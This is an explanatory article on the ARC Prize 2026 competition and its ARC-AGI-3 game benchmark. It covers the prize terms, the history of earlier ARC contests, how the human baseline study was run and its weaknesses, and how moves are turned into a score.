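# The ARC Prize 2026 award for matching human performance on ARC-AGI-3

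## What the prize offers and what an entrant must beat

ARC Prize 2026 is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) competitions with a combined prize pool of $2 million. Its largest single award, the $700,000 Grand Prize, is for the first eligible AI system to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) made up of 135 small video games without instructions. The score compares the number of moves an AI needs with the number people needed when they first played the same games. The organiser, a non-profit called the ARC Prize Foundation and usually known as ARC Prize, opened the contest on 25 March 2026 and announced the results on 4 December, with the $700,000 still unclaimed, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

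The offer often reaches people in a garbled form. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news article about the launch, has the garbled version in its headline. No $2 million award exists. The sum is the pool for three separate tracks, and The Decoder itself, in the article's last lines, describes it as the prize money of the contest as a whole. Nor is the offer open to "any AI". ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code as open source and to run it without an internet connection, which shuts out every system that works only through its maker's servers, ChatGPT and Claude included. (The headline went on to report that every frontier model scored below 1%. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day, and in March this was true. By 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on one of the hidden sets of games,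 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and later models have gone higher still.)

### The advertised prizes

The three tracks are ARC-AGI-3 ($850,000), its predecessor ARC-AGI-2 ($700,000) and a prize for research papers ($450,000), which does add up to $2 million.

| Track | Award | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grand Prize | $700,000 | First eligible system to score 100% |
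| ARC-AGI-3 | Top scores, five places | $75,000 | Guaranteed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Milestone prizes, two rounds of $37,500 | $75,000 | Guaranteed; solution already open source |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Progress prizes, eight places | $275,000 | No minimum score |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grand Prize for the best write-up | $275,000 | Guaranteed |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Bonus | $150,000 | A score of at least 85% |
| Papers | Top papers, three places | $75,000 | Guaranteed |
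| Papers | Outstanding papers pool | $375,000 | High marks from the judges, at the hosts' discretion |

Most of the $850,000 for ARC-AGI-3 depends on a perfect score. The foundation guaranteed only $150,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the page with the terms of this track. Half of the guaranteed money goes to the five best final scores, however low they are: $40,000 for first place, then $15,000, $10,000 and two prizes of $5,000. The other half is split equally between two milestones, 30 June and 30 September, when the three best solutions already released as open source earn $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500. A team that releases its method in June can therefore win money long before the contest ends, but its rivals can spend the rest of the contest improving on that method.

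ARC-AGI-2 is an older test made of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that transforms the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This is the format's last year in the competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists progress prizes of $15,000 to $75,000, a bonus for reaching 85%, and $275,000 for the best written account of a solution. This last award is also called the Grand Prize, but it is separate from the $700,000 one. The foundation promised at the launch, in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that the $275,000 would be awarded this year. Older accounts of the track may not match these figures, because before the launch *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* listed a different split of the track's $700,000 total, with $425,000 for first place alone.

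For the third track, the Paper Prize, ARC Prize sets aside $75,000 for the three best papers and a further $375,000 for papers that judges score above 4.5 out of 5 on average. Every paper must describe a working entry on Kaggle, the competition website that runs entrants' code on hidden games and ranks the results. The entry need not do well, because performance is only one of six criteria. The others include novelty and how well the paper explains why the method works.

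Of the $2 million, $1.225 million, a little over 60%, depended on a score threshold or on the judges' discretion. Even if every entrant had done badly, the advertised terms would have committed the foundation to about $775,000, including the ARC-AGI-2 progress prizes, which have no minimum score. However, ARC Prize awards everything at its sole discretion and may issue more or fewer prizes than it announced. The foundation promised to carry the $700,000 over to the next annual competition if nobody won it, but said only that it "intends" to roll the 85% bonus forward to 2027.

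### What the foundation means by AGI

The contest grew out of AI researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many it already has. Chollet made the proposal in a 2019 paper, published along with the first ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) benchmark. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has run a contest every year since 2024.

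Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so the foundation uses its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical paper on the benchmark, reserves the term for a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The efficiency requirement matters most here. AI can play Go at a superhuman level, but the foundation attributes such results to memorisation and retrieval. It wants to see a system learn an unfamiliar task in about as many tries as a person would take.

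Efficiency could mean several things: how much data a system needs, or how much time, computing power or risk. The foundation folds all of these into a single count of moves, and itself calls this an "opinionated" decision. A move, or *action*, is anything the player sends to the game that affects the game's state. Reasoning between moves costs nothing, and neither do calls to other software. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,000, and a run with the same moves at a tenth of the price would have earned exactly the same score. So the benchmark holds an AI to a human standard in the number of moves it makes, and leaves money and electricity out of the comparison. (Entrants to the contest do face limits on hardware, but those are conditions of entry and play no part in the score.)

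Under the technical paper's definition, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches or exceeds human efficiency in moves, averaged over all the private games, which it sees for the first time. While the benchmark was still in development, the foundation came close to equating this with AGI. It wrote on a 2025 web page, *ARC-AGI-3*, that we can declare AGI once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. In the 2026 paper it is more guarded, and treats the gap between AI and people as a moving target that calls for new versions of the test as AI improves. The later position is easier to defend, because grid games can show that a system does not yet learn the way people do, but they are only a small sample of "any skill a human can" learn.

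### A game from the player's seat

The public game ls20 is a fair example of what an entrant's system must play. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. No text explains what the coloured shapes are for, and the foundation withholds the games' longer, informal names because they would hint at the goal. Nothing changes until the player makes a move, though a short animation may follow, so quick reflexes don't help.

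The benchmark's controls are five keys, an undo, a click on a chosen cell, and a reset that restarts the level. Each game accepts only some of these, and players can see which ones, according to ARC Prize's *Actions*. In games with clicking, players are not told which of the grid's 4,096 cells respond to a click. Ls20 is simpler because it uses only four keys, for up, down, left and right, as Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) note in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*.

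*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes what the player has to find out. The lower left corner shows a figure that the paper calls the key. A goal on the board has its own figure, and the player can enter it only when the two figures match in shape, colour and orientation. There are six shapes, four colours and four orientations, so 96 keys are possible. The player changes the key by stepping on certain floor tiles. A white plus rotates it, and other tiles change its colour or shape.

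The researchers call it a "key", but nothing on the screen looks like one. The foundation bans letters, numbers, cultural conventions such as green for "go", and recognisable pictures of real things, and it lists keys as an example. It lets players rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects behave as if they had aims.

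Level 1 of ls20 needs a single turn of the key. In the six complete human recordings that Aioanei and colleagues analysed, players finished it in 13 to 39 moves. The foundation makes the first level of every game easy on purpose, as a tutorial, and accepts that random moves will sometimes complete it. In ls20, the probability of that is 1 in 355. Later levels had to remain unbeaten through a million random moves in the foundation's own testing.

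Those later levels get harder mainly by combining changes to the key. Level 2 needs three turns, level 3 needs two turns and one change of colour, and level 4 needs three changes of colour and one of shape. On level 5 the key is wrong in all three respects and needs seven changes in total. The player also has a limited supply of moves and loses a life when it runs out, so anyone who got through level 1 by accident, without noticing what the white plus does, will soon struggle. The details vary between versions. Rudakov and colleagues played a 2025 preview with eight levels, in which pick-ups that refill the supply of moves first appeared on level 2 and the last level showed only part of the board. The current version has seven levels.

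The foundation names four abilities that the games test, and ls20 requires all of them. Exploration is stepping on an unfamiliar tile to see what happens. Modelling is turning that observation into a rule that predicts what the tile will do next time. Once the rules are clear, planning and execution involve finding a route that crosses the right tiles before the moves run out, and changing it if something unexpected gets in the way. Goal-setting is working out what counts as winning. Aioanei and colleagues found that an AI model got this wrong in two of four recorded plays of level 1. It treated the level as complete once the key matched the goal, although it still had to walk into the goal, and it turned the key five times in one play and nine in the other.

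### Public games and hidden games

The game ls20 cannot count towards the prize because anyone can play it in a browser. It is one of 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games for demonstration and practice. With a starter kit from ARC Prize, an entrant can edit one Python file, watch it play on a laptop and send it to Kaggle with a single command. A high score on the public games means nothing in itself. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves.

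The scores that matter come from 110 hidden games. Fifty-five of them form the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test frontier models over the internet. It accepts a small risk of leaks there, since the games have to reach a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The remaining 55, the fully private set, are for the competition, and only a handful of partners have access to them. Aioanei and colleagues, who entered the contest, put the number of hidden games in a Kaggle run at 110, which matches the two sets together. (At the launch the foundation spoke of "hundreds" of games. It did try out 414 candidates on people, but the finished benchmark has 135.)

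Hidden games that closely resembled the public ones would be a poor test of learning, and the foundation believes its earlier benchmarks had this problem. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions, until the hidden puzzles were mostly familiar. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched colours to numbers using ARC's own code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the model's scores depended on it.

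The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the public ones and use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public set. The foundation also wanted every game to differ from every other. Its test was that two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An entry built around a language model has two parts, the model and a harness. The model has to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used one called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compressed it to fit the contest's limits. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its memory and sends its moves to the game.

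A harness can greatly improve a model's score on one game and make no difference on another. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game tr87, but 0.0% both ways on bp35. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses are a poor guide to general intelligence and excluded them from its official ranking of frontier models. Entrants on Kaggle may use them but must build them without seeing the games that decide the prize.

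## How the terms grew out of earlier ARC competitions

Most of the 2026 conditions predate ARC-AGI-3. The hidden test set, the ban on internet access, the limited hardware and the requirement to publish all come from earlier contests on static grid puzzles. Some of these conditions changed because of what entrants did.

### From $20,000 to a $600,000 Grand Prize

Chollet hosted the first ARC contest on Kaggle in 2020. It offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize still presents that low score as the first strong evidence that Chollet's ideas were on the right track. Icecuber's program used brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations for one that fitted the examples. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-2*, their paper on the second version of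 the test, that the teams had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly with variations on the same brute-force search.

Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos, then ran two "ARCathons" with Chollet, each with $100,000 in prizes. Michael Hodel won the 2022 edition, which drew 118 teams. In 2023 more than 265 teams took part, and Team SM and Jack Cole's MindsAI tied for first place at 30%. Before the ARC Prize Foundation existed, Chollet and Lab42 also planned a yearly contest on a successor to the first test. According to Lab42's *What is ARC?*, the contest would run until somebody solved more than 90% of the hidden puzzles, and the organisers would engrave the winners' names.

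Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024, with a Grand Prize of $500,000 for solving at least 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. When nobody had won it after three months, the organisers raised it to $600,000 (ARC Prize, 2024), as they had promised at the launch. Entries could run for up to 12 hours on a single Nvidia P100, a data-centre graphics chip (GPU) from 2016, with no internet access. The previous contest had allowed only five hours on a weaker chip.

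The limits on computing and internet access drew the most complaints. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) replied that without a limit on computing, a brute-force search could pass for intelligence. This was a reasonable worry after the 2020 results. But the passage the organisers quoted in support, from Chollet's 2019 paper, is about how much experience and prior knowledge a system needs, not processor time. The internet ban is easier to defend because it makes cheating harder and keeps the hidden puzzles off other people's servers.

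The organisers gave less justification for the 85% threshold. At the launch they equated it with average human performance on the public evaluation puzzles, but researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. After somebody pointed this out, ARC Prize corrected the mistake and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". It had considered 95% to 100% but chose a lower figure, partly to allow for imperfections in the test.

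Entrants had to put their code and methods into the public domain to claim any money. The organisers wanted a counterweight to closed research at the big AI companies. They also warned that the prize would stay open after a private success until someone reproduced the work in public.

By November, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. A team called the ARChitects had the highest score eligible for a prize, 53.5%, using *test-time training*, which means adjusting a model's parameters on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. MindsAI scored 55.5% but chose not to publish its method, and so gave up first place and $25,000. ARC Prize (2024) conceded that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups. In the 2025 contest, teams had to publish before they saw their final scores, so they could no longer wait for the result before deciding whether keeping their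 method secret was worth more than the prize. MindsAI published its method that year and came third.

### Why o3 could not claim the prize

On 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the contest had closed, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 finally passed 85%. The model reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing.

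The foundation now puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. Other estimates differ because OpenAI had not set a price at the time of the test and later released a different version of the model. The foundation's first estimate, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles on the smaller setting, or about $17 each, with no figure for the larger one. Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. Both estimates for the larger run are far above the roughly $5 per puzzle that the foundation had paid people to do the same work.

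The ban on internet access kept o3 out of the competition, because entries had to run on Kaggle's machines and o3 ran on OpenAI's. The following year's terms name o3 as an example of what the ban excludes. The model would also have been ineligible because OpenAI had not published its code and the contest was over. The foundation had tested o3 for a separate public leaderboard, which allowed internet access but carried no prize money. That leaderboard capped spending at $10,000 per run, so the 75.7% result took first place and the 87.5% result did not qualify.

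The organisers had already written in June that they would keep the prize going if someone beat the test privately, and in December they promised to run the contest until an efficient open-source system reached 85%. But ARC-AGI-1 was becoming less useful as a test, and not only because of o3. According to the foundation, a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could already score 81% on the private puzzles. If the contest had used the same puzzles for another year, someone might have won the Grand Prize by doing little more than combining old entries. The foundation therefore moved the prize to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for 2025, so an open-source system that matched o3's score on the old puzzles would have won nothing.

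The score is also harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored 53% at its medium setting.

### ARC Prize 2025 and what carried over to 2026

The 2025 Grand Prize was $700,000, again for a score of 85%. Up to five teams could share it, and if nobody won, it would continue in the next annual contest. ARC Prize doubled the computing power to four Nvidia L4 GPUs, which it estimated was worth about $50 per entry (ARC Prize, 2025). Each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 new puzzles, so the computing came to about 21 cents per puzzle. The terms also mentioned an efficiency of roughly $2.50 per puzzle, but the hardware limit was much tighter.

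In 2025, the foundation used half of the 240 puzzles for the public ranking during the contest and the other half to decide the prizes. It separated them because every contest from 2020 to 2024 had used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and it estimated that those contests gave out about 10,000 scores in total. Each time entrants change a program and see how the score changes, they learn a little about the hidden puzzles without ever seeing them. The foundation computed scores on the deciding half only once, after the 2025 contest had closed.

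No team came near 85%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that Nvidia's NVARC team won with 24.03%, at 20 cents per puzzle. NVARC built on the ARChitects' method from the year before and added a large amount of synthetic training data. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI scored 12.64%.

Closed models tested outside the contest scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $30. These scores are on the semi-private puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable with NVARC's, but the gap is large. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that reaching 85% was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it cheaply still needed new ideas. Opus 4.5 was under the nominal limit of $2.50 per puzzle, so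 price alone would not have excluded it from the contest.

The table compares the main terms of the two contests with those for ARC-AGI-3. A hardware limit remained in 2026 as well.

| Term | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (ARC-AGI-3 track) | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool for the whole contest | $1.1 million | $1 million | $2 million | Raised |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | Kept |
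| Score required | 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Raised, on a new test |
| Recipients | Up to five teams | Up to five teams | First eligible agent | Sharing dropped |
| If nobody wins | Contest continues | Prize carries over | Prize carries over | Kept |
| Internet access | None | None | None | Kept |
| Deadline for publishing code | Before payment | Before the final score | Before the final score | Kept |
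| Prizes for top scores | $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | Raised |
| Milestone prizes | None | None | $75,000 | New |

The 2026 Grand Prize kept its name and its $700,000 amount, but the conditions changed. The 2025 Grand Prize required 85% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, that score would have qualified a team for the $150,000 bonus on that track and perhaps a progress prize. The Grand Prize now required 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In 2024 the organisers had deliberately left room for flaws in the test, but a 100% threshold leaves none, so a single faulty hidden game could prevent an otherwise perfect entrant from winning.

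### The preview contest of summer 2025

While the 2025 contest was still running, the foundation tried out its new format in a much smaller preview contest. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, sponsored the preview, which offered $5,000 for first place and $2,500 for second. It opened on 18 July 2025 and took entries until 10 August. The foundation announced the winners on 19 August.

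Entrants could practise on three public games. One was ls20, the key-matching game described earlier. In ft09 the player matches a pattern, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until they reach the right heights. Three hidden games decided the ranking. (The headline of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) has two hidden games, but the rules further down the page have three.)

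Unlike any of the Kaggle contests, the preview let entrants use closed models over the internet. Entries that did so had to cost less than $1,000 in fees and finish within eight hours. Entries that did their own computing got eight hours on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming graphics card. Prize-winners still had to publish their code. The foundation planned to test only about ten entries and reserved the right to exclude any it thought had been tailored to the public games. It received twelve and tested eight.

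StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58% and 18 completed levels. Its lead developer was Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, an AI research group in Zurich, and Jack Cole of MindsAI advised. The agent passed each 64-by-64 frame through a small neural network of the kind used for images, which predicted whether each key press or possible click would change the picture. According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the notes published with the code, the agent then favoured the actions most likely to change something. It learned from the results as it played. On vc33 it clicked nearly 350 times to no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

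This method works better than pressing buttons at random, but it doesn't involve working out the goal of the game. StochasticGoose completed levels by happening on winning sequences of moves. It made 255,964 moves in total, more than 14,000 for each level it completed.

Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, came second with 6.71% and 13 levels. It kept a map of the game, with screens as points and actions as links between them, and crossed off actions that led in circles or did nothing. Whenever it made progress, it marked how far each earlier screen on the map had been from that success. It then retrained a small image network on those distances to rank its next actions by how promising they looked. Unlike StochasticGoose, it could therefore learn something about the direction of the goal, but only after reaching a first success by chance. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* puts both winners in the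 same class because they explored as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance.

The full results in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) show that an entry called Fluxonian, which combined a language model with a small purpose-built programming language, scored 8.04%, more than Blind Squirrel, but won neither of the two main prizes. The foundation had asked entrants to complete as many levels as possible and ranked them by that number, while the percentages measured how their moves compared with those of human players. Fluxonian completed only five levels, but it used 11,890 moves, against Blind Squirrel's 109,108. It would have come second by percentage, which is the only measure that counts in 2026.

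The foundation admitted that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the full benchmark, it decided to accept a level only if a random player would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, though tutorial levels, such as the first one in ls20, could be easier. It also decided to use "score" only for the comparison with people and to report completed levels separately.

The foundation also made more practical changes. It added an undo button and a clear list of the actions each game accepts, both of which players had requested. Developers wanted to run games on their own machines because training an agent through the foundation's servers was slow, and the foundation later released a toolkit for this. It also promised to cap the length of runs, since some brute-force agents had looped through so many moves that their recordings reached tens of gigabytes.

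Smit told the podcast host Tim Scarfe that the winner, StochasticGoose, had been a brute-force search, and explained why its performance collapsed once the organisers scored entries on how few moves they used. Tufa Labs later changed its method, and the system that won it the first milestone prize in 2026 has a language model write code to play the games.

The preview did not give the foundation a usable human standard. More than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 games on the foundation's website, and it had counted only each person's first recorded run. But some people might have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded run might not have been their first attempt. The foundation used the data to see how much players and levels varied, but not for official scoring, and planned a controlled study with more than 200 participants.

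## Who the untrained humans were and how well they played

After the preview, the foundation ran a controlled study of nearly 500 members of the public, who played games they had never seen at a test centre in San Francisco. They varied in age, income, education and line of work, and the foundation did not select them for puzzle-solving experience or ability. It used the results to show that people can finish every game and to set the number of moves against which it scores AI.

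### The test sessions

The 90-minute sessions took place on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each participant received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished, and played about nine games on average. The organisers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30. Players had one attempt at each game, and could restart their current level but not return to completed levels.

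Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described the players' instructions in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a post published with the human data on 14 April 2026. Players saw the same short prompt as the AI models and a list of the actions each game accepted. Nobody mentioned the foundation or AI testing to them. They also had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so they had to keep track of the rules in their heads.

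The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts totaling 427.9 hours of play, but Kamradt's post gives 458 participants. The foundation doesn't explain the difference in either place. One count may leave out people whose sessions were excluded, but that is a guess.

The number of attempts is also lower than expected. If 486 people had played nine games each, they would have made almost 4,400 attempts, but there were 2,893, or about six per person. This may be partly because the foundation counted a session as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves. Anyone who gave up after a few moves is therefore not counted as a failure.

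The foundation also excluded a small group of participants who rushed through the games, dropping hard ones to try more of the easy ones. It thought they had misunderstood the pay scheme. But they may have understood it, since a player who has 90 minutes and earns $5 for each finished game has good reason to abandon a hard one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the foundation's previous human study, which paid people in a similar way.

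Even the participants whose data were kept often stopped early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well under the 20-minute limit, while the median successful one took 8.1 minutes. The completion rates therefore partly measure patience, and some of those who failed might have succeeded if they had kept going.

### What "100% solvable" means

The foundation's main claim about the study is that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. It means that for each game, at least two of the about ten people who tried it completed every level the first time they saw it, playing independently. The claim does not mean that any one person can finish all 135 games. The study could not have shown this, because at nine games per session, someone would need more than six sessions to play just the 55 games reserved for the competition.

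The foundation released recordings of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of these attempts, or 42%. The rate varied widely between games, as this selection shows.

| Game | Levels | Players | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| wa30 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
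| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The overall rate is a little low because of lp85, a game the foundation had already used in the 2025 preview, which has far more attempts than any other. Without lp85, the rate is 45%. Kamradt's post describes five or more finishers as typical, and 16 of the public games had that many.

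Finishing a game is a demanding measure, because a player who fails only the last level counts as a failure. Across the public games, people completed a little under two thirds of the levels they could have completed. On bp35, the game with the lowest completion rate, four of the 12 people who failed were one level short, and at least ten of the 14 players completed six levels or more, so they had clearly learned a good deal about the game. On ka59, three of the ten players never completed a level. On cd82, everyone who got past the second level went on to complete all six, so the difficulty was all at the start.

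Earlier ARC tests show the same gap between what at least one person can solve and what the average person can. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. At least one person solved 790 of them, but the average score was 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the evaluation puzzles. The foundation's leaderboard listed a human panel at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the foundation's data that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private puzzles.

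### What a typical person would score

The foundation also shows humans at 100% on its pages for individual ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, for example, lists "Humans" at 100% in the table of AI scores, although only 5 of the 14 testers finished that game. Neither the technical paper nor Kamradt's post gives an average score per person.

The LessWrong user momom2, with help from the AI model Claude, roughly estimated from the graphs in the technical paper that humans scored 40% to 80% on average. This range is wide, but the published data fit it. Kamradt showed a chart of ten players for the game re86. Five finished, of whom four scored 100% and one scored 89% for using too many moves. The average would be 49% even if the other five had scored nothing, and they would get partial credit for the levels they completed.

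An AI that played like an average tester would therefore fall far short of the 100% needed for the $700,000. The human standard for each level comes only from people who completed it (since April 2026, from the upper-median player among them), so those who got stuck do not lower it. To score 100%, an entrant has to finish every game, including those that most testers failed. This is harder than "matching untrained humans" sounds, because the standard is closer to an imaginary player who never gets stuck and is about as quick as a typical successful one.

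These estimates come from the public games, and it is unclear how they apply to the hidden ones. The technical paper describes the hidden games as harder. ARC Prize contradicts this in its later testing policy, where it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and tells developers to expect higher scores there. The policy does not compare the public games with the fully private set, which decides the prize.

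In an online discussion after the launch, Chollet wrote that, across the whole benchmark, roughly two to eight of the ten people who tried a game finished it, and usually five or more did. The range cannot be exact, since all ten players finished r11l. If this holds for the competition's games, people finished them about as often as they finished the public ones. Outsiders cannot check this because the foundation has released recordings only for the public games.

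### Games that people could not finish

A candidate game that fewer than two people finished went back to its developers, who looked at which levels had stopped people, watched recordings to find out why, and revised the game. The foundation dropped some games altogether. About two thirds of the candidates were left out of the benchmark, though not necessarily because people found them too hard. Games also had to withstand random play and differ from one another.

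The foundation kept only games that people had finished, so the 100% figure was guaranteed. momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking" (reworking an analysis until it gives the desired result). That is too harsh, because the foundation published its rule and a game that nobody can finish would be useless for comparing AI with people.

The objection does hold for how the foundation presented the numbers at the launch. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people in a group had finished, while the AI figure is one system's score for both finishing games and using few moves. Comparing the average person's score with the model's would have been fairer. It would have made little difference in March, when the best frontier model scored 0.5% and even the low end of momom2's estimate for people was 40%. But once AI scores reach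 40% to 80%, it matters a great deal whether "human level" means the average tester or 100%.

Requiring two finishers is also a fairly weak guarantee that a game suits ordinary people. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten players finish it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%, so the foundation would accept roughly a quarter of such games. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem for the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which had to pass a similar test.

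The public games bp35 and sp80 each had only two finishers, so the human standard for the last level of each game is based on two people. That is too few to tell whether they were lucky. If a hidden game also had so few finishers, entrants must match a standard that could have been quite different with another group of testers.

There is some independent evidence that people other than the foundation's testers can finish the public games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recruited paid participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked them to think aloud as they played. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people, covering all 25 public games.

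Participants had up to an hour for each game, which made the conditions easier in one respect. They had to beat a practice game within ten minutes before they could start. The researchers kept only the completed games, so their data do not measure how often people fail.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary people

Soon after the launch, critics objected that people who sign up for paid puzzle sessions are not a fair sample of the public. Chollet replied that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or under-employed, and that they were regular people, not Stanford graduate students. Many AI benchmarks instead use experts with doctorates as their human standard.

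This is a good answer to the suspicion that the foundation had recruited experts, but a weaker one to the charge of self-selection. Everyone in the study lived within reach of a San Francisco test centre, had 90 minutes free on a weekday and chose to spend them taking part. Being out of work is weak evidence of how good someone is at puzzles. Kamradt's post describes the people who tried each game as a "small uncontrolled panel".

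The direction of the bias is unclear. People who enjoy puzzles may have been more likely to come, which would make the panel better than average. But someone who finished four games earned only $20 in bonuses on top of a fee of at least $115, so people with no interest in the games had a good reason to come but little reason to persist with a hard level. The short unsuccessful attempts suggest that at least some players gave up quickly. A random sample of adults, with a larger reward for finishing, would have given better evidence of how well people can play.

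The players were also "untrained" only in that they had not practised these games. The foundation tried to avoid similarities with existing games, but people still used what they knew. In 37 of the 144 completed games that Liu and colleagues studied, the player compared something on the screen to something outside the game. One person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work.

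Players could rarely work out the rules in advance from such guesses. The researchers compared when a player first understood a rule with when the rule first took effect, using an AI model to label the recordings and checking a sample by hand. Players understood the rule beforehand in only 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4%. Mostly they tried things and watched what happened, often without any particular theory to test.

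The players also made many mistakes. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal, about seven per completed game, and the players recovered from 916 of them. This recovery rate is probably higher than it would be for people in general, because these players all eventually finished. The failures show that even successful first-time players waste moves, and the foundation's human standard includes such moves too.

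## How the score is computed and what 100% requires

The official score on ARC-AGI-3 is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). An entrant must score 100% to win the $700,000, so even minor scoring details, such as how much credit an AI gets for beating people on a single level, can determine whether the entrant wins.

### How moves become a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every command that affects the game as a move, including an undo. Moves made while working out the rules count the same as moves made while carrying out a plan, so an AI that explores a level and then plays it perfectly is still scored on its exploratory moves.

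For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of moves, fewest first, and uses the middle player's move count as the human baseline. If the number of players is even, it uses the higher count of the middle two. The baseline is therefore the third-place player's count whether four or five people completed the level. Because the foundation does this separately for every level, the baselines for one game can come from several people, some of whom never finished the game.

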